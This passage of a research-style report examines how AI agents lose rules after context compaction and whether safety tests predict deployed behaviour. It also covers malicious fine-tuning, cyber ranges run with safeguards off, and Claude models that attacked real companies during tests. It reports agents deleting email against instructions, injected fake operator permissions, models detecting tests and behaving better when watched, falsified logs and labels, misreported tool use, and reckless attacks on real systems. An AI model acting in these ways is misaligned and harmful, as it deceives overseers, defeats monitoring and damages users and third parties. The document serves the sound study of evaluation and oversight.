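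However, agents rarely broke the rules they had lost. Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction in runs with no earlier cheating. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the users' sessions, they violated seven of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the first violation came before any compaction, when the agent still had the full rules.

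This is consistent with Chen's 38%, because the harm from losing a safeguard depends on how likely the agent is to break the rule without it. Chen ended every conversation with a request to break the rule, whereas an agent that has lost a ban on internet access may have no reason to go online. Yue's case was closer to Chen's tests, because a request to clean up an inbox leads almost directly to deleting email.

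### Keeping rules outside the summary

A harness can store rules separately and add them back after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. Pinning added only about 47 tokens, and in a separate test agents completed 99% of permitted tasks. Rules also survived in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Many harnesses don't summarise this message, but an ordinary user often can't edit it. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message and by 45 for rules loaded from memory.

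After the incident, Yue's agent said it had saved her rule in its memory. The saved rule helps only if the harness reloads the memory after each compaction or the agent looks it up.

The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each of the user's messages and add any lasting instructions to a list. The model caught 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. It did worst on rules about actions, such as Yue's, catching 88% of them.

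Even a list that always contained the rule would not have prevented every deletion in the inbox experiment, because the agent still deleted email in 13% of sessions after a reminder. If the list had contained the rule in 88% of sessions, and the agent had deleted email in 37% of the rest, the overall rate would have been about 16%. This is roughly half the original 30%, but still far too high for an agent with access to someone's real inbox.

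Other text can also lead an agent to break a rule in the conversation. When Chen added a fake message from the operator saying that the pinned rules no longer applied, agents broke them in 17% of runs. A label stating that nobody could override the rule through the conversation reduced this only to 10%.

Summaries can even contain false permissions. Chu (2026) found this in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, which tested small open models on simulated office tasks. In one case, a man approved the renaming of a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary still listed the approval. Such errors appeared in at most 1.3% of summaries in the main test. Agents working from these summaries acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs, and in seven when Chu replaced the false statements with neutral text. Adding the correct permissions to the end of the summary was less effective,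 reducing unauthorised actions only from 53 to 42 of 142 runs in a test with planted false approvals. A harness should therefore remove false approvals as well as restate the rules.

### Enforcing the rule in software

Yue could have given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, so that she didn't have to rely on its instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the rule and the permission in 1,200 simulated runs, some of which included a mailbox. The researchers deliberately removed the rule from the summary, so their results show what happens after an agent loses the rule, but not how often agents lose it.

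| | Forbidden action possible | Forbidden action impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in view | 9% | 0% |
| Rule missing | 55% | 0% |

The zeros are guaranteed, because an agent can't do something the software doesn't allow. But they show the advantage of this kind of safeguard, which doesn't depend on what the summary includes. The 9% shows that a written rule can fail even when the agent can see it.

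Some harnesses could turn a user's words into a software check. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to delete a file only after backing it up. A language model converts this into a stored rule that names deletion as the sensitive action and the backup as the required first step. The harness can then check each proposed deletion against the rule. This still depends on a model noticing the instruction and converting it correctly.

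Some instructions are hard to enforce with software. Software can easily block emails to addresses outside a company, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has explained its plan clearly enough. A block also has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. Yue's agent ran typed commands, so removing one delete tool might not have stopped it from deleting emails, but blocking all deletions at the email account would have.

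Approval prompts would have been a compromise, but after several hundred of them Yue might have started clicking without reading. Approving one complete list of proposed deletions would have been easier, provided the software then allowed only those. Her messages to stop had the same weakness as her original rule, because both were only text in the model's input. A stop command that the harness carried out itself would not have depended on the model following it.

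### Testing beyond the first compaction

Yue's weeks with the toy inbox were in effect a test, and the agent passed. But if that inbox never filled the context window, the test could not have shown how the agent would behave after compaction, no matter how long it ran.

Testers can make compaction happen sooner by lowering the threshold that triggers it. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a setting for how full the context window can get before compaction starts. The default is 90%, and with a much lower value even a toy inbox would trigger compaction.

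A short conversation makes the test too easy, however, because more of it fits in the summary. In one set of Wang and colleagues' conversations, the best open summariser kept around 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000. The test conversation should be as long as the real ones and go through as many compactions. In one of Chen's experiments, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

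Besides being long, a useful test states a local rule early and later gives the agent a reason to break it, as a full inbox did in Yue's case. Users' real sessions are a good source of such rules, and testers can also start from a recorded conversation. They need to record the agent's attempts, their effects, and whether each summary kept the rule. Otherwise, when a session ends without deletions, they can't tell whether the summary kept the rule or the agent lost it and happened not to delete anything.

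## Predicting how a model behaves when it is not being tested: the GPT-5 series

A tester can make a fake inbox as long as a real one, but the model may still notice that it is fake. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, observation acts as a safeguard that prevents harm during the test but is gone when the model works for real users. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent could see whether a supervisor was present, whereas a language model has to rely on clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

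Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs, and recognition prevents a share s of the harm it would otherwise have done in those runs. If the recognised runs are otherwise no more dangerous than the rest, the coverage of observation is

c = a · s.

If a model recognises half of its tests and then behaves perfectly, it causes harm twice as often in use as in the tests.

### How often models notice

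*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ways to measure a model's awareness of being tested. Testers can ask the model whether a record comes from a test or from real use, to see whether it can tell the difference. They can also search for remarks such as "this looks like a test" in its answers or its chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before answering.

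Such remarks are now common in safety tests of the newest models. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found them in 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5 and 41.1% from GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 50.6%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports significantly more of these remarks than in earlier models.

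Models can pick up this habit from training that has nothing to do with safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows an older model, o3, through a stage of training meant only to make it more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

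Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this silent recognition in six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator, and used the difference to score other prompts. In every model, this score separated real conversations from an honesty test better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and a prompt's score was almost unrelated to whether the model then mentioned a test. The score may partly reflect differences in style, since the tests and the conversations came from different collections.

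### Whether noticing changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed remarks about a test in models' chains of thought. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos, the model cooperated more with misuse, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

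Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the adjustment can work, but the researchers had trained this model to behave differently in the first place.

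Other experiments found much weaker or inconsistent effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026) also inserted and removed remarks about a test in open reasoning models, but the answers changed little or not at all. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) internally adjusted models' awareness of being tested and found that the direction of the effect differed between models.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Deleting a model's remark that it is being tested doesn't remove the recognition, so Knecht and colleagues' result may mean only that the remark had little effect. Adjusting the model's internals targets the recognition more directly but can cause other damage. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments made models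 produce empty or broken answers, so a model that becomes less careful after an adjustment may have lost other abilities as well as its suspicion that it is being tested.

Awareness could also make a model behave worse in a test than in use. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by offering malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test exaggerates the danger and s is negative. But other companies' models have mistaken real systems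 for simulated ones, so a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still attack real systems.

Whether awareness undermines a test result also depends on how large the result is. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognised half of its runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its true rate would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. To explain the whole difference, awareness would have to prevent 99.5% of Astra's falsifications, so Astra would have to recognise nearly every run as a test without saying so. Apollo, which had three days for testing, concluded more cautiously that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

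In 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had so often recognised them as tests. In the same passage, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says it expects that the model recognised many more without saying so.

Developers can't solve the problem by waiting for the remarks to disappear. One of OpenAI's tests pressed o3 to falsify a log. Near the end of its capability training, o3 falsified the log in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it ("metagaming") in 54.9%. The released version falsified the log in 0.7% of runs and metagamed in 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write its reasoning down. A model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring could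 misbehave wherever it believes nobody keeps logs.

### How deployment simulation works

Another approach is to give the model as little as possible to notice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested new models on conversations that real users had already had with older ones:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations and delete everything after each one.
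2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Graders, which are also language models, check each reply for known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is its predicted rate.
5. After release, the same graders check the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This resembles Waymo's replay, but OpenAI can check its forecasts once the model is in use, whereas Waymo could never observe the collisions its operators had prevented.

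The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as presenting invented facts as true.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a real test, because the team made the others in retrospect. The team registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and revised them on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results.

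### What the forecasts got right

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both forecasts.

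Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI normally relies on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models answered them badly. For harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts gave no direction. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was correct in nine of ten and the prompts in seven.

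Results on difficult prompts can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves in real use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe help with violent wrongdoing on 4.1% of the challenging prompts, up from 1.8% for GPT-5. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 19.7 for GPT-5.1, and the simulation correctly predicted a fall. The overall rate can fall even when a model gets worse at the hardest requests, because it can improve on ordinary ones, which are far more numerous.

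### What they got wrong

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
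| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change does badly on behaviours selected for having changed, and a developer can't select them before release. But the simulation can give warning of new problems, which assuming no change never can, and it correctly predicted that misreported tool results would triple.

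The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

The team's audit did better with calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. In a simulated release of that model, the audit would have found the behaviour before real users encountered it. But this is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

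### Separating two kinds of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues took another measurement after release. They put GPT-5.4 back into the simulator, this time with conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. The total error then splits into two factors:

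predicted / observed = (predicted / re-simulated) × (re-simulated / observed).

The ratio of predicted to re-simulated rates shows the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the simulator stay the same. The ratio of re-simulated to observed rates shows the effect of the simulator, because both rates come from conversations with GPT-5.4. These effects can cancel out. If the simulator doubles a rate and the older conversations halve it, the predicted rate matches the observed rate despite both errors.

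With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which it has since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different results a month later. Such differences are likely to matter for calculator hacking, which depends on the browser tool.

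Changes in the conversations mattered less, perhaps because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 and people used both for much the same things. A model with new abilities would attract new requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work in that case. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

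### Whether the model notices the simulation

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness of whether it was being tested across real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests. In each setting, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the records and guessed whether they came from a test, and monitors searched the chain of thought for signs of this awareness.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
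|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy guesses that it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model remarks on an alignment test | 0.018% | at most about 0.05% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | at most about 0.3% | 0.84% to 76% |

The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as the real ones, which is expected because everything except the last reply is real. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here. Before a release, a new model must continue an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

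Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other programs. OpenAI can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems, so another language model imitates the tools. In a first version, a judge that compared each simulated record with the real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5% when the imitating model got access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. A figure of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two records apart.

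Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra also showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mix of older models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra's habits rather than the simulation. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's results, in which the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The awareness Astra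 expressed therefore doesn't explain why it had fewer flags, though unexpressed awareness still could.

### What the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also excluded traffic from other companies' software that uses the models. People may ask for different things in a chat they expect to vanish, and the ChatGPT forecasts do not cover those requests.

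The model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would respond or how the conversation would develop. If a new model is more likely to reinforce a user's delusions, for example, the harm may build up over many replies. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered only how often misbehaviour occurs, not how severe it becomes.

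Rare harms are a bigger limitation, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If people had 100 million conversations with the model after release, it would happen about ten times. That is far too many for a catastrophic failure, so OpenAI still uses tests designed to provoke the worst behaviour.

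The graders also need to read the chain of thought to recognise some kinds of dishonesty. Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's did. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is useful but not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

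### Behaviour that no test triggers

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's answers can't rule out every hidden danger. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on certain inputs, called triggers. Let ε be the chance that a test input is a trigger, δ the chance that an input in real use is one, L the extra harm on a trigger (from 0 to 1), and m the number of test inputs.

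The tester encounters no trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the two models have behaved identically, although their harm rates in use differ by at least δL. Any estimate must then be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava shows that, for the worse of the two, the expected error is at least

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up one in ten real inputs but only one in a million test inputs, and the model causes harm either on every trigger or on none. Its true harm rate is then either 10% or zero, and after 100,000 random tests the expected error in estimating it is still at least 2.3 percentage points. If one in 1,000 test inputs were a trigger, 2,996 tests would give a 95% chance of finding one, consistent with the rule of three.

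That result applies to testers who draw inputs at random. Srivastava's general limit for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers is much weaker. It is proportional to ε instead of δ, so in the same example it guarantees an error of only about 0.00002 percentage points. Srivastava shows that even these testers can miss a harm that occurs in every real conversation, but only by assuming that someone holds a secret key for producing triggers, and that the testers can neither work out the key nor run the calculation the model uses to recognise a trigger. The result also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

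The theorems are about the worst possible models, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary models have such triggers. But a trigger doesn't have to involve deception. For example, a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow may be sold to someone who drives in snow every day.

Looking inside the model can help if researchers have a probe that detects when a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when a trigger is active and when it isn't, then by Srivastava's formula about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Some of those samples have to come from real use, which a new model hasn't had yet.

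Deployment simulation weakens one of Srivastava's assumptions, that the tester has no access to inputs from real use. If a trigger is a phrase that users often type, it will be about as common in the replayed conversations as in real ones, and the model will soon respond to it during the simulation. But a trigger could be something the replay doesn't contain, such as a live website's response or a date after the release. OpenAI could then discover the behaviour only by checking real conversations after release, and only if its graders recognised it.

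## Tests run with the safeguards switched off

Testers who don't know how much harm a safeguard prevents can remove it before the test. The harm rate they observe is then the risk without the safeguard. Researchers did this with robots by turning off the safety filter in simulation. Language model developers do it mainly to find out what someone could do with a model whose protections had failed or never applied.

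Testing with the safeguards off avoids having to guess c, but the result overstates the risk if the safeguards stay on at deployment. The test itself can also cause harm, because the safeguards aren't there to stop the system.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban users, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. The owner of the copy can also train it further, which may remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The company can't take the weights back.

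Testing an open-weight model behind the company's filters would reveal little about its risks, because people who download the model can run it without those filters. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.

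OpenAI then compared the dangerous versions of gpt-oss with other models. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields, which implies that gpt-oss was below that level too. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

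The "worst case" is the worst that OpenAI's team could produce before the release. Other people can keep working on the same weights for years, with better training methods and more computing power. AISI has found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget. But few malicious users have OpenAI's staff, equipment and knowledge of the model, so the test may overstate what most of them could do soon after release.

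The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If each new release is only 5% more capable than the best one available, each looks harmless by this standard, but after ten releases the total increase is 63%. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level. But OpenAI set that level itself and was judging a model it wanted to release.

Wallace and colleagues hoped their method would guide tests of future open releases. AISI's published summaries of its work on later open models instead describe comparisons of their hacking ability with that of closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models. The summaries don't mention any attempt to make the models more dangerous before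 testing, so a determined user might get more out of them than these results suggest.

Developers can try to build a safeguard into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Such a safeguard comes with every download, but it may last only until someone trains the model on the missing material. AISI tested this approach on open protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

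### A simulated company network without defenders

OpenAI keeps its strongest models on its own servers, where its safeguards do apply. Testers still switch the safeguards off to measure what the models can do. In November 2026, AISI asked a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to take control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

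GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported in April that a model had for the first time completed an easier AISI network with weak defences, in three of ten attempts. Unlike that network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

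AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards used in the public service. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the other test conditions. The table shows how each condition probably affects an estimate of the risk that someone using the public service could break into a well-run company's network.

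| Condition in the test | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards off | Too high |
| Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to attacks | Too high |
| Some of Windows' built-in protections off | Too high |
| Security updates only up to some point before September 2026 | Too high, except for companies that update slowly |
| Better starting access than AISI intended | Too high |
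| A narrow goal, gaining control of one set of machines | Too high, because an attacker would still have to use that control |
| No real employees to deceive and no neglected old systems | Too low |
| No person helping the model, and room for better software and larger budgets | Too low |
| No cloud services, which most companies use | Unclear |

Most of the conditions make the estimate too high, but nobody has measured by how much. The extra access came from a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Runs that used this shortcut tested only the later part of the attack. If a model always completed that part but could get past the outer machines only half the time, its success rate for the whole attack would be about 50% instead of 100%. AISI could measure the effect of the extra access by correcting the router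 and repeating the test.

The lack of defenders may also hide a difference between the two successful models, which both scored 100% in the test. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and ending it. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would succeed about 45% of the time, but one lasting 42.6 hours would succeed only about 11% of the time.

The result is more reliable as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures show that the favourable conditions didn't make the network easy for every model. The result doesn't mean that the newer models can break into anything. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges based on real software and hardware, and solved none in the hardest category.

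Switching off the safeguards was right if the result is used for OpenAI's ratings, which are based on capability. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find serious unknown flaws in many real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported a "Critical" rating for both models. The router error and the missing defenders still matter for this rating because they affect how well defended the target was.

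The risk from public use also depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for patterns across conversations, and an attack lasting many hours gives it more chances to detect it.

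The results of the test without safeguards would also apply to public use if an open model became equally capable. At the lag of four to seven months AISI measured, this would happen between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns against this kind of projection. Its measurements predate the latest jumps in closed models' hacking ability, and open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

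### Election answers through the developer interface

Testers can also switch off safeguards without meaning to. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions from voters. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Mistakes in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, with errors in a third of its answers, compared with a tenth of ChatGPT's.

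Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers ran part of the test through its API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

The reply is good evidence against a large effect on the answers themselves. The missing safeguards would have had to prevent 70% of Claude's errors to bring its error rate down from one in three to ChatGPT's one in ten. Even 50 answers from each interface would probably show a difference that big, but they could easily fail to show a smaller one, such as a fall from 33% to 25%. Bot Mutiny's summary gives no figures for the comparison.

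Comparing answers could also miss a safeguard that isn't part of the answer. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration*, users who ask about registration or polling places on Claude's website see a banner directing them to a nonpartisan source of voting information. The banner might stop someone from relying on a wrong date even if both interfaces give the same answer. Anthropic also runs its released models with extra monitoring and instructions for election topics, though monitoring for abuse wouldn't correct a wrong deadline.

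The API results are the relevant ones if, for example, a local newspaper builds a voting guide on the API without adding its own protections, while the web results are relevant to people who use Claude's website.

The same dispute arose before the 2024 election, when Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* described similar tests. Staff at Meta and Google said the consumer versions would best reflect their work on accuracy. Anthropic said it would add its election safeguards to its chatbot first and hoped to add them to the API later. Testers could largely settle the dispute by asking the same questions through both interfaces and publishing both error rates, along with any banner or link the user saw.

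### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

A hacking test can do damage while it is still running, whereas a wrong answer in an election test harms nobody unless a voter relies on it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that should have taken place on an isolated network.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet.

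| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet investigated in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept describing them as simulated |
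| Internal research model | Broke into one company after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually recognised that they were real, and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour. One of the systems that installed it belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords or keys from that system to get further into the company's network.

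Anthropic found the first three incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic made contact with had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

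The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access. Nobody had checked the setup thoroughly enough, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic argued in July that the models had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, because it had told them there was no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values.

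In September, Anthropic revised that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

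Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Both the network setup and the models' behavior can explain the harm, because an isolated network would have prevented it and a more careful model would have stopped when it found an open connection.

Running the tests with the usual safeguards on would also have prevented the harm. Anthropic later checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. But three cases are weak evidence of how many such attacks a safeguard would catch. A filter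 that blocks only 37% of them has a 5% chance of blocking three out of three.

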